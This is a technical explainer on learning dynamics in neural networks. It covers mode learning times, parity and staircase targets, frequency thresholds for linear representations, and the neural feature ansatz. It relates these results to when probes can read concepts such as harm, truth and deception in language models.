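1. Multiply the first equation by p and the second by q. The right-hand sides are now the same, so p² and q² grow at the same rate. Weights that start out equal ("balanced") therefore stay equal.
2. By the product rule, τ da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a).
3. If p = q, then p² + q² = 2a, and so

da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ.

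Growth is slow while a is small, speeds up as a increases, and slows again as a approaches s. The result is an S-shaped curve. If a starts at a₀, it reaches half its final size at

t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1).

With a₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 1 reaches half its final size after about 3.5τ, and a mode of strength 0.1 does so after about 23τ. When the strong mode is 90% complete, the weak one has grown only from 1% to 2.4% of its final size. In the example with the four living things, the half-way times are 1.5τ for what they share, 2.2τ for the distinction between animals and plants, and 3.5τ for the finer differences.

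Smaller initial weights make the stages sharper. With a₀ = 0.000001, the two waits grow to about 7τ and 58τ, but the rise from 10% to 90% takes no longer than before.

This order depends on having two layers. In a network with a single weight matrix, the equation is db/dt = (s − b)/τ, and every mode reaches half its final size after 0.69τ, however weak it is. Lazy training also removes the order, as one can see from step 2. If p² + q² starts out large, it hardly changes while the network learns the mode, so all modes approach their final sizes at the same rate.

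The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs and specially arranged initial weights. In simulations, Saxe and colleagues found that it was a good approximation for small random weights, although competition between modes delayed learning somewhat. They also trained a network with a tanh nonlinearity on 32 items with 1,000 features, generated from a family tree. The network's modes rose along roughly the predicted curves, but they warn that this match probably depends on the task.

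### What makes a mode strong

The assumption that all inputs vary equally hides the role of frequency. Suppose instead that an input is switched on in a fraction f of the examples, never together with another input, and that the target is m when it is on. The same derivation then gives

da/dt = 2af(m − a)/τ,

and the mode reaches half its size at t = (τ/2fm) · ln(m/a₀ − 1). Here f is how common the distinction is, and m is how much it changes what the network should predict. A tenfold drop in f makes the wait ten times longer, and a tenfold drop in m has nearly the same effect. So a common distinction that barely helps prediction can arrive as late as a rare one that helps a lot.

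Yang and colleagues prove a similar rule for two concepts that occur in the same inputs, such as shape and colour. The time a network takes to learn a concept is inversely proportional to the product of the concept's strength in the inputs and its strength in the targets. Their proof assumes that the output weights are always optimal for the current features, and that the contributions of the two concepts and their interaction are perpendicular to one another. Under this rule, a network is slow to learn a concept that is weak in the inputs, even if the targets depend on it heavily.

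With finite, noisy data, a weak distinction may never arrive at all. In their 2018 paper, Saxe and colleagues consider a category of Kₒ items and K_f features, hidden in a dataset of Nₒ items and N_f features. Each of the K_f features occurs with probability r in members of the category and with a lower probability r₀ elsewhere. What matters is the category's *coherence*:

C = SNR · KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f), with SNR = (r − r₀)² / (r₀(1 − r₀)).

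If C is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category. For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 items and 1,600 features, and a category contains 40 of the items and affects 40 of the features. If those features occur in 40% of members and 10% of other items, the SNR is 1 and C is about 1.26, just enough for the network to learn the category. If the category has only 20 items, C drops to 0.63 and the network does not learn it unless membership affects 80 features instead of 40.

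The same paper shows mathematically why networks usually learn broad distinctions before fine ones. When items inherit features down a family tree with occasional mutations, the broadest splits are the strongest, and the network learns stronger splits first. This order depends on the data, however. If birds and fish were opposites in most respects, so that their similarity was negative, the split between them could be stronger than the one between animals and plants, in which case the network would learn it first.

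### What a learning time means for a probe

A mode's size also determines the hidden activations. Along mode k, the activation of item i is √aₖ times the item's entry in vₖ, apart from a rotation that depends on the initial weights. The animals and plants in the example above are therefore √a apart, where a is the current size of the mode that separates them. This distance grows during training, while the direction between them stays the same.

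Until the network learns the third mode, its activations for canary and salmon are almost identical, so it gives both a score of 0.5 for flying. Then the canary's score rises to 1 and the salmon's falls to 0. The 2018 paper calls such temporary mistakes *illusory correlations* and proves that a single-layer network never makes them.

These formulas predict when a distinction becomes prominent, which may not be when a probe can first read it. Without noise, a probe could separate canary from salmon however close their activations were. But if each class forms a bell-shaped cloud with a standard deviation of 0.1, then for a mode of strength 1 that starts at a₀ = 0.001, the best probe misclassifies about 44% of examples at the start of training and almost none at the end. So if the noise in the activations stays about the same, the learning time is also a rough guide to when a probe can read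 the distinction.

A probe should do equally well on two networks trained from different small random weights. Saxe and colleagues prove that two networks that solve the same task with the smallest possible weights have the same dot products between activations, even if no unit in one resembles any unit in the other. A probe's performance depends only on these dot products. Training comes close to such a solution from small initial weights but not from large ones.

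### Word vectors

In language, the patterns that a network can learn include which words tend to occur together. Word2Vec learns its vectors by predicting each word's neighbours. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced its loss with a simpler approximation. They proved that, with suitable weights on the word pairs, training then makes the dot products between word vectors approximate a matrix M. In a simple case its entries are

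M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / ½(P_ij + P_iP_j),

where P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and P_iP_j is what it would be if words occurred independently. The entry is 0 for words that meet as often as chance predicts, 1 if they meet three times as often, and −2 if they never meet.

The modes are now the eigenvectors of M, its independent patterns of co-occurrence, and each mode's strength is its eigenvalue λ. The variance of the word vectors along a mode follows the same S-shaped curve as before, with a learning time of (1/λ) · ln(λ/a₀), where a₀ is the initial variance. Karkada and colleagues prove this for vectors that start aligned with the modes. For very small random initial vectors, they drop terms that they expect to be negligible, so the derivation is not yet a complete proof.

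They then trained the model on 2 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with standard settings as well as very small initial vectors, and the modes appeared at close to the predicted times. The first three were about people, government and geography, which are common topics in an encyclopaedia. War came around tenth, and by the hundredth mode there was no recognisable theme. The approximation seems to lose little, since the simplified model solved 65% of a standard set of word analogies, compared with 68% for the original Word2Vec.

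More abstract concepts are spread over many modes. The difference between "went" and "going", for example, involves a handful of strong modes, many of them related to history or change over time, and a large number of weak ones that mostly add noise. As the network learns these modes one after another, the differences for many such verb pairs first become more alike and later less alike. A concept like tense is therefore not learned at a single time, and its direction may be most consistent partway through training. Accuracy tests can miss the later decline in consistency. Karkada and colleagues found that analogy scores sometimes stayed high even as noise increased, because the words had also moved further apart and the right answer was still the nearest one.

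*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why the differences line up. It treats each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, that determine how often the word occurs with other words. The paper shows mathematically that this is enough to produce relations like king − man + woman ≈ queen, even with various kinds of noise. The model also agrees well with co-occurrence statistics from Wikipedia.

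*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) instead assumes that words sit on a tree of categories and co-occur less the further apart they are. Measured co-occurrence falls off quickly with distance on such a tree. In this model, word vectors with few dimensions capture broad categories, and each further dimension adds a finer one. Karkada and colleagues show that, in their setting, comparing models of increasing dimension is equivalent to following one large model through training. Together, these results imply that word vectors learn broad categories first.

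### Next-token prediction

A language model predicts the next token from everything before it, so co-occurrence between single words is only part of what it can learn. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, use a matrix with a row for every word and a column for every context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training data and 0 otherwise, and they then subtract each column's average. They ignore the layers that compute a context's activation and optimize the activation directly. With squared error, this model is exactly the two-layer linear network. In the limit where the initial values go to zero, each mode of the matrix appears abruptly, at a time proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the mode's strength.

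Language models are trained with a different loss, cross-entropy. Zhao and Thrampoulidis observed the same order with this loss in experiments but could not prove it. They also trained a two-layer transformer on sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is …". After 20 passes through the data, the model could distinguish animals from plants. Finer groups, such as things that live in water, emerged between passes 40 and 200.

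On text from children's stories and Wikipedia, individual modes mostly made no sense to a human reader, but combinations of them did. In the stories, the first two modes together picked out verbs, the third separated past tense from present tense, and the fifth picked out forms ending in "-ing". If a concept needs several modes, the network has not fully learned it until it has learned the weakest of them. The theory assumes that activations have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words. Real models have far fewer, so they may never learn some modes. Zhao and Thrampoulidis expect such a model to keep only the strongest ones, and a small synthetic experiment supports this.

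*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues) models text as generated by hidden concepts. In this model, the next-token prediction loss and gradient descent together favour representing those concepts as directions.

### Changing the order by weighting the loss

The order of learning also depends on how much each example counts in the loss. Zhao and Thrampoulidis work out a case in which half of the possible next words are common, each following R contexts, and the other half are rare, each following one. Distinctions among the common words have strength √R, and distinctions among the rare words have strength 1. With R = 100, the network learns the common distinctions ten times sooner. (The advantage is only the square root of the frequency here because every context has an activation of its own, so repeated examples share less than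 in the formula with f above.)

If the squared error on every common example is divided by R, all strengths become 1 and the network learns all modes at the same time, as simulations confirmed. This delays learning of the common distinctions, but the network learns the rare ones no earlier than before.

As predicted, an image classifier trained without reweighting learned common digits before rare ones. It had 100 training images for each of two handwritten digits and 10 for each of two others. By step 13 it recognised the common digits but still got the rare ones wrong, and it needed about 60 steps to get everything right.

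### Frequency thresholds in real language models

Large language models also seem to learn simple patterns first. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that as pretraining went on, every tested model's predictions came to match the statistics of longer and longer word sequences. The predictions also began to correlate with similarity of meaning after the first 10 to 100 steps. These measurements are of the models' output, so they don't show when a direction formed inside the models.

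The best evidence on that comes from Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They studied 25 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, and left one of them out of the analysis. For each relation they looked for a linear map,

o ≈ As + b,

that turns the activation s for a subject (France) into the activation o from which the model predicts the object (Paris). To test whether the model uses the map, they ran it backwards. They calculated what change to the activation for France should make the model answer "Rome", made the change, and checked the answer. The *causality score* is the share of such edits that work.

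Their main models were from OLMo, a family whose training data are public, so they could count how often each subject and object had appeared together up to a given checkpoint. Across eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens, the correlation between these counts and the causality score was 0.82. The average score exceeded 0.9 once a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together often enough:

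| Model | Approximate co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 1,000 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 2,000 |
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 4,000 |

The threshold did not depend on when in pretraining the co-occurrences happened. A relation that appeared about once every 41 million tokens would reach 1,000 co-occurrences by 41 billion tokens, and one that appeared once every 2 billion tokens would reach 1,000 by the 2-trillion-token checkpoint.

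The formula with f predicts a fixed count. Its waiting time t is proportional to 1/f, so the number of relevant examples required to half learn the mode, f times t, is the same for common and rare distinctions. In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's version, more frequent distinctions would need more examples. The agreement with the first formula is encouraging, but it is only an analogy between a linear network and a transformer. The formula also can't explain why the threshold is around 1,000, or why the smaller OLMo model needed four times as many co-occurrences as the larger one.

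Merullo and colleagues do not claim that frequency causes the linear maps to form. The maps also tended to be good for relations on which the model answered accurately, and frequent facts may differ from rare ones in other ways. The correlation was only 0.42 for commonsense relations, and the relation between stars and their constellations did not fit the pattern. Some relations had good linear maps well below the threshold, so a relation does not have to cross it to have one.

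These are also maps between many subjects and many objects, whereas a direction for harm or truth has to separate two classes across all sorts of text. It isn't obvious what one would count either. "France" and "Paris" are easy to find in a corpus, but a deceptive sentence usually contains no word that marks it as deceptive. We therefore can't apply the figure of 1,000 to safety concepts.

### The prediction for safety concepts

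The expected order does carry over. Distinctions that are common in the training text and help to predict many tokens should become prominent earlier than those that are rare or barely affect prediction, which may never become prominent.

Violence, crime and illness are common topics, and each makes many words more likely in the sentences that follow, so a direction for harmful subject matter should form early. The difference between a harmful request and a harmless one that mentions something dangerous is much finer. Whether a statement is true may help little in predicting the next few words, because false statements are mostly written in the same style as true ones. A speaker's intention to deceive should be an even weaker signal, since most text never reveals it. This ranking is inferred from the theory, without measurements of how strongly each concept affects the text, although probes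 on the Pythia models' checkpoints can test when truth becomes linearly readable. Concepts that are products of simpler ones may take longer to learn than their frequency suggests.

Post-training can change the order, because it changes what the model has to predict. If the example conversations show an assistant refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, whether a request is harmful determines how the reply begins. Both f and m are then much larger than they were on web text, and a direction that was weak after pretraining could grow quickly.

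## Why do some concepts appear only after a long delay?

A linear network learns a pattern sooner if the pattern's inputs correlate more strongly with the targets. For some concepts this correlation is zero. Suppose each input to a network is 1 or −1 at random, and the target is the product x₁x₂x₃. This target, the three-input version of XOR, is called a *parity* because its sign depends on whether the number of negative inputs among the three is even or odd. Knowing x₁, or even both x₁ and x₂, doesn't help predict the product. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, point out that a partly correct guess about which inputs matter predicts the target no better than a completely wrong one, because the product of any other set of inputs is uncorrelated with the target.

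A linear network never learns such a concept. A nonlinear network can, but the gradient towards the right inputs is tiny at first, so the concept may take a very long time to appear.

### Three inputs among a thousand

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare this parity with a *staircase*, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, which depends on the same three inputs. With d = 1,000 inputs in total, a network in the kernel regime needs on the order of d³, or a billion, examples to learn either target. In the rich regime, the staircase is far easier to learn.

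To see why, take a hidden unit σ(w · x) whose weights all start at about 1/√d ≈ 0.03. While the network's output is still close to zero, the gradient on w₁ is the average of y · x₁ · σ′(w · x), where y is the target. For the parity, y · x₁ = x₂x₃, since x₁² = 1. This product averages zero and correlates with σ′(w · x) only through w₂ and w₃ together, so the gradient is about w₂w₃ ≈ 0.001. For the staircase, y · x₁ = 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, and the constant term alone gives a gradient of about 1. Once w₁ has grown, the target's x₁x₂ term gives w₂ a gradient of about w₁, and later x₁x₂x₃ gives w₃ a gradient of about w₁w₂.

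The table shows the useful part of each gradient, which is the part that distinguishes a relevant input from an irrelevant one. It leaves out constants that depend on σ.

| Weight | Parity, at the start | Staircase, at the start | Staircase, once w₁ ≈ 1 | Staircase, once w₁ and w₂ ≈ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.001 | 1 | – | – |
| w₂ | 0.001 | 0.03 | 1 | – |
| w₃ | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 1 |

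Each term of the staircase makes the next one easy to learn. The parity has no intermediate terms, so all three weights have to grow together from near zero.

Training times differ even more than some of these gradients do, because single examples are noisy. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) gives a rough derivation for training that uses one new example at each step.

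1. Each example also pushes every weight by about η, the learning rate, in a random direction. Over T steps these pushes add up to about η√T. To keep them from swamping the initial weights, η√T must be at most about 1/√d.
2. A weight with a constant gradient of 1 reaches a size of about 1 when ηT ≈ 1. The parity's weights, if all three equal α, grow at the rate α², which takes until ηT ≈ √d.
3. Together, these conditions give T ≈ d for the staircase and T ≈ d² for the parity.

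With 1,000 inputs, the staircase takes about a thousand steps to learn and the parity about a million, again leaving out constants and logarithms. With 10,000 inputs, the staircase would take about ten thousand steps and the parity about a hundred million.

For inputs of 1 and −1, the 2022 paper proves that, in the mean-field regime, a number of examples proportional to d is enough to learn the staircase but not the parity. The d² scaling for this parity is a conjecture. The 2023 paper proves that scaling for a product of three Gaussian (bell-curve) inputs, using a modified procedure that trains the layers one after the other and limits the size of the weights.

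### The information exponent and leap complexity

The same scaling had already appeared in a simpler problem, where the target depends on a single unknown direction θ in the input. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, follow the overlap m = w · θ between the learned weights and this direction, both scaled to length 1. A random start gives an overlap of about 1/√d. If the average loss near m = 0 has the form

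φ(m) = φ(0) − c mᵏ + …, with c > 0,

then k is the *information exponent*. The gradient towards θ is proportional to mᵏ⁻¹, so a larger k means a weaker signal at the start. Training needs about d examples if k = 1, d log d if k = 2 and dᵏ⁻¹ if k is 3 or more, up to further logarithms.

With Gaussian inputs and squared error, a small change to the target can change k. Let z = θ · x. The target z³ correlates with z, so k = 1. But z³ − 3z is uncorrelated with both z and z², so k = 3, and with 1,000 inputs the number of examples rises from about a thousand to about a million. The theorem assumes that every step uses a new example, that the noise is limited, and that the average loss depends only on m and falls steadily as m rises from 0 to 1. *Leap complexity* extends the idea to targets with several relevant inputs. Write the target as a sum of products, and let S₁, S₂, … be the sets of inputs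 in these products. Then

Leap = min over orderings of maxᵢ |Sᵢ \ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sᵢ₋₁)|.

A function's leap is the largest number of new inputs that any one product adds when the products are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. The staircase has a leap of 1, x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 2, and the parity has a leap of 3. With Gaussian inputs, powers count too, so z³ − 3z also has a leap of 3. The information exponent describes only the start of training, whereas the leap also covers what happens after the network has learned the first terms.

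Abbe and colleagues conjecture that training takes about d^max(Leap − 1, 1) steps for fully connected networks with squared error, independent inputs and a target that depends on only a few of those inputs. The conjecture excludes some symmetric targets. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, but its three inputs are interchangeable, so their weights stay equal and the network takes much longer to fit the product.

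Other methods can follow the same order. *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025) proves this for a relative of recursive feature machines that learns by reweighting. The exponent still matters when a target contains many features. If the features' directions are nearly perpendicular, it sets how fast the number of examples needed grows with d, according to *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024).

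### Why probe accuracy stays flat and then jumps

For the parity with 1,000 inputs, the equation dα/dt = α² has the solution α = 1/(√d − t), with time measured in units of 1/η. The weights take half of the total time to double from 0.03 to 0.06, but only the last 3% to double from 0.5 to 1. The product x₁x₂x₃ contributes to the hidden unit's response in proportion to α³, which rises even more abruptly, from 0.00003 at the start to 0.0002 at half-time and 0.125 when α is 0.5. A probe for the product should therefore stay near chance for most of training and then improve quickly.

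Abbe and colleagues prove a version of this for narrow hidden layers and Gaussian inputs. If training of the hidden layer stops too early, no choice of output weights, and therefore no linear probe, fits the target noticeably better than a constant, even with unlimited data. A wide random layer could make the parity readable without training, as it does for XOR with two inputs, but with 1,000 inputs that would take on the order of a billion units and a billion labelled examples.

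The linear networks' S-shaped curves also start slowly, but the wait grows only logarithmically as the initial weights get smaller. In the parity's equation, starting with weights ten times smaller makes the wait ten times longer.

Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of small network, including transformers, to compute the parity of two to four of their 10 to 30 inputs. In almost all of them, accuracy stayed flat for a long time and then rose sharply. Meanwhile the largest change in any weight grew steadily, so the network was making progress even while its accuracy was flat. None of the networks succeeded unusually early, and the time to success depended mainly on the initial weights rather than on which examples came up, so training was not just a random search.

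Adding a simple term to the target can remove the plateau. In an experiment by Abbe and colleagues with 500 Gaussian inputs, a five-layer network got stuck when learning z³ − 3z but not when learning the sum of z and z³ − 3z. On a staircase target, a network in the 2022 paper learned the products one after another, from shortest to longest. A probe for the longest product would still improve late, but not long after probes for its parts.

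### Results that weaken the delay

The estimates so far assume that the network sees each example only once. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeating a batch can remove much of the delay. In the first step, each example moves the weights along its own input, by an amount that depends on its label. When the network sees the same example again, the hidden units' response to it already depends on the label, so the second gradient contains powers of the label such as y³.

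For y = z³ − 3z, the average of y · z is 0 but the average of y³ · z is 324, so the second step has a strong signal. In simulations with 5,000 inputs, two steps on the same batch found part of the direction, while a network given new batches learned nothing. This disproved a conjecture in the 2023 leap paper about how much reusing a batch could help.

Reusing examples does not help with every target. The parity's label y is always 1 or −1, so any function of y has the form a + by and correlates with a single input no better than y does. Barak and colleagues found that networks could still learn parities from a smaller, repeated set of examples, but some networks first memorised the training set and only much later did well on new inputs.

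*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the *generative exponent* k* as the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. It proves that a broad class of efficient algorithms needs at least about d^(k*/2) examples, and gives an algorithm that succeeds with about d^max(1, k*/2). For z³ − 3z, k* is 1, so a thousand examples could be enough instead of a million. But some functions remain hard, such as z² exp(−z²), which has a k* of 4 according to *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026). *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that very noisy labels can also make a target hard for efficient algorithms, even when k* is only 2.

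The choice of loss matters for a related reason. Gradients of the squared error depend on y only through averages of y times some function of the input, while gradients of other losses can depend on other functions of y. Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries* that the difficulty of finding the relevant inputs depends crucially on the loss.

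A language model's loss treats each possible next token separately, so part of a concept can produce a gradient if it makes just one token more likely, even if its effects would cancel out in a single numerical label. This suggests that concepts with no usable parts are rarer in next-token prediction than in the problems above, but none of these theorems covers language models.

### Transformers and structured data

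A transformer may have to find the right positions in a text as well as the right features. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) tested this with outputs that are parities of selected input bits. The training plateaus were longer with more bits, but intervening on attention, the mechanism that combines information from different positions, made learning immediate. The delay therefore came from finding the right bits rather than from computing their parity. Runs with different initial weights learned the outputs in different orders and at different times, so the timing in one run may not carry over to another. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) also finds that learning where to attend is the key step in overcoming the plateau.

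However, a delay does not prove that a concept is composite. In *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026), even when transformers predicted a second token from the first alone, their learning time grew with the vocabulary size V, in proportion to V for dense grammars and to √V for sparse ones.

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) offers a different explanation of why transformers struggle with complicated products. It bounds the gap between performance on training data and on new data by a quantity proportional to the number of products times the cube of the length of the longest product. This bound is three times larger for the staircase than for the parity, so it cannot explain why the staircase is faster to learn.

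Real data may also contain a shortcut. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) trained a ReLU network on an XOR problem with a third input that also revealed the answer: it was Δ for one class and −Δ for the other. The network adopted whichever solution was faster to learn. It relied on the third input when Δ was above about 0.82 and learned the XOR when Δ was smaller. If a simple cue such as alarming wording usually accompanies a composite concept such as harmful intent, a network may learn the cue first, and a probe for the concept could score well by detecting the cue.

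### When would a safety concept follow its parts?

Truth can be composite in this sense. "Paris is not in Italy" is true because it negates a false claim. If x₁ is 1 when the underlying claim is true and −1 when it is false, and x₂ is −1 when the sentence negates that claim and 1 when it doesn't, then the sentence's truth value is x₁x₂.

Deception might be a composite concept, since it depends on both what a speaker believes and what the speaker says. The theory suggests that if the parts of a safety concept each help to predict text, they should become prominent first. The network then has to combine only a few prominent features instead of searching through thousands of inputs, so the concept should follow soon after if it also helps prediction. It might become readable even if it doesn't help, as XOR does in a random layer. If the parts don't help on their own, the concept may stay unreadable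 for a long time and then appear suddenly.

Applying this to a real model requires knowing a concept's parts, how much each part improves prediction by itself, and how many new parts the model has to combine at once. It also requires an estimate of d, the number of candidates the model has to search through, which is hard to define for text because earlier layers keep creating new features. Barak and colleagues leave open to what extent natural language contains parity-like problems.

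The delay also depends on the statistics of the inputs. The theory assumes independent inputs, and in the parity example each is positive half the time, but features of text are neither independent nor balanced. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ were each positive 80% of the time, their product would have a correlation of about 0.3 with each of them, so the network would have a usable gradient from the start.

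## Which directions does the gradient outer product say a network will amplify?

In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) conjectured that each layer of a trained network amplifies the directions to which the network's output is most sensitive. This sensitivity is easy to compute for any network at any checkpoint. A network can be sensitive to an input that doesn't correlate with the target on its own. For example, no single input of a parity correlates with the target, but flipping any relevant input flips the answer of a network that has learned the parity. If they are right, a concept direction that a model uses should also become prominent.

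### Amplification and sensitivity

A layer multiplies its input activation h by a weight matrix W before applying its nonlinearity. If a concept shifts h by a vector θ, it shifts Wh by Wθ, which has the squared length

‖Wθ‖² = θᵀ(WᵀW)θ.

The matrix WᵀW, called the *neural feature matrix*, therefore determines how much the layer amplifies each direction in its input.

Sensitivity has a matrix of its own. Treat the network's output f as a function of h, and let ∇f list how fast the output changes with each coordinate of h. The *average gradient outer product* (AGOP) over n training examples is

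AGOP = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ.

For a direction z of length 1, zᵀ(AGOP)z is the average of (∇f(hᵢ) · z)², the squared rate at which the output changes along z. If the network has several outputs, the AGOP is the sum of their matrices. *K-Inverse-RFM* (Pasternak, 2025) points out that a coordinate that never affects the output has only zeros in its row and column, so multiplying the data by the AGOP sets that coordinate to zero.

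The *neural feature ansatz* (NFA) is the conjecture that the two matrices match:

WᵀW ∝ (AGOP)ˢ for some power s > 0.

In mathematics, an "ansatz" is an educated guess. Raising such a matrix to a power keeps its main directions and changes only how strongly it weights them. The 2022 paper had no exponent, and later work often uses s = 1/2.

### A linear example

Suppose a linear network has learned to multiply its first input by 4 and its second by 1. Its matrix is diag(4, 1), with 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The gradients are the same for every example, so the AGOP is diag(16, 1).

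If two layers contribute equally, each is diag(2, 1) and W₁ᵀW₁ is diag(4, 1), the square root of the AGOP. With four layers, each is diag(√2, 1) and W₁ᵀW₁ is diag(2, 1), the fourth root. If two vectors of equal length enter the four-layer network, one along each direction, the first is 1.4 times as long as the second after one layer, 2 times after two, 2.8 times after three and 4 times after four. So a direction that matters to the output becomes more prominent with each layer, and each layer of a deep network contributes only a little.

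Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that the exponent is 1/L for any linear network with L layers, if its initial weights are balanced. This means that neighbouring layers satisfy W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ, and gradient descent with very small steps preserves the balance. For two layers the proof takes one line:

AGOP = W₁ᵀ(W₂ᵀW₂)W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)².

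Each further layer adds one more factor of W₁ᵀW₁.

Ordinary random weights are not balanced, but *weight decay* balances them over time. It adds the penalty (λ/2)‖W‖² to the loss, which steadily shrinks weights that do little to reduce the rest of the loss. The imbalance between neighbouring layers then falls in proportion to e^(−2λt), and the two sides of the ansatz converge. In one experiment with five linear layers, the cosine between the two matrices rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000 after it. The high starting value shows that the two matrices can be similar before the network has learned anything, so similarity alone is not evidence of learning.

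### The original evidence

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks. They started the first layer near zero and subtracted the initial weights from the final ones, so the comparison mostly reflected what training had added. The median correlation between the neural feature matrices and the AGOPs was above 0.85. On four tasks with photographs of faces, such as detecting a smile or a necktie, the correlation in the first layer was between 0.97 and 0.998.

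The ansatz also helped identify which features networks were using. A network trained to detect lipstick was right on 90.8% of test photographs, but both matrices put most of their weight on the eyes. When the researchers replaced everyone's lips with those of one person, accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points. Replacing the eyes cut it by 27 points, to slightly above chance, so the amplified direction corresponded to a cue correlated with lipstick.

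The proofs in the 2022 paper cover much less than the experiments. They concern cases such as a single training example, a single step of gradient descent, or two linear layers. One theorem covers deep ReLU networks, but it assumes that all layers after the first are random and extremely wide. Under these assumptions, the ansatz holds for any first layer, trained or not. A high correlation is therefore evidence of feature learning only if WᵀW has also changed substantially since initialisation.

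Even then, two matrices can be highly correlated overall but still differ for a single concept such as truth, just as two NTKs with a cosine similarity of 0.99 can.

### Recursive feature machines

The AGOP can be computed for any smooth function, not just a neural network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used this to give kernel methods, which normally rely on a fixed measure of similarity, a way to learn features. Their *recursive feature machine* (RFM) works as follows.

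1. Start with M equal to the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike.
2. Fit the training targets by kernel regression, where the similarity of two inputs x and z falls with the distance (x − z)ᵀM(x − z).
3. Compute the AGOP of the fitted function.
4. Replace M with the AGOP, or a power of it, and go back to step 2.

M takes the place of WᵀW. After an update, differences along important directions reduce the similarity between two inputs more than before, and differences along unimportant directions reduce it less.

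On the 121 tabular tasks, RFMs averaged 85.4% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the same kernel without feature learning and 79.4% for neural networks. On 12 tasks with photographs of faces, their main feature matched a neural network's almost perfectly. Researchers have since used RFMs to extract concept directions from language models.

A target can be sensitive to an input that is uncorrelated with it, as parities show. For the target x₁x₂x₃, the gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂x₃, which averages zero, but its square is always 1. The AGOP of the target is therefore 1 on the diagonal for each of the three relevant inputs and 0 everywhere else. For the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the diagonal entries are 3, 2 and 1, in the order in which a network learns the three inputs. In both cases the first layer should amplify the separate inputs and not their product. The product is not a direction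 in the input, so a composite concept like this can only become a direction in a later layer.

*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) tested RFMs on parities of two, three and four inputs out of 50. M concentrated on the right inputs within five rounds, given 500, 5,000 and 50,000 examples respectively. With half as many examples for the four-input parity, the RFM improved abruptly after a delay, much as neural networks do. The delay makes sense because the first fit barely depends on the right inputs. Each update amplifies them slightly, which makes the next fit depend on them more.

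This feedback works only if the first AGOP already picks up some of the relevant directions. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves that the first AGOP can identify all of them even when the fitted function has captured only the simpler part of the target. But *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) finds that for a quadratic target with d inputs, the share of the AGOP that falls on the relevant directions vanishes if there are far fewer than d² examples (a million when d is 1,000). The estimate for gradient descent on a target with an information exponent of 2 was only d log d, or about 7,000, so an RFM can need many more examples than a network.

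### Sudden accuracy, gradual features

Delayed generalisation, often called *grokking*, is the best-known case of a network that seems to learn something suddenly. The usual example is modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 60 + 3 equals 2 modulo 61. A network trained on some of the possible sums soon gets all of them right but fails on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the remaining sums jumps to 100%.

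*Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the jump with RFMs, which use no gradient descent. An RFM fits its training data exactly in every round, so the training loss is zero from the start and cannot explain the jump. For about the first eight rounds, accuracy on new sums stayed near zero and the test loss hardly moved. Then accuracy rose quickly to 100%.

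Meanwhile, the feature matrix M had been improving steadily. Its final form has diagonal stripes, because each entry depends only on the difference (or sum) of its two numbers modulo 61. M's distance from this pattern shrank almost linearly over the first ten rounds, and the similarity between the current AGOP and the final one also rose gradually.

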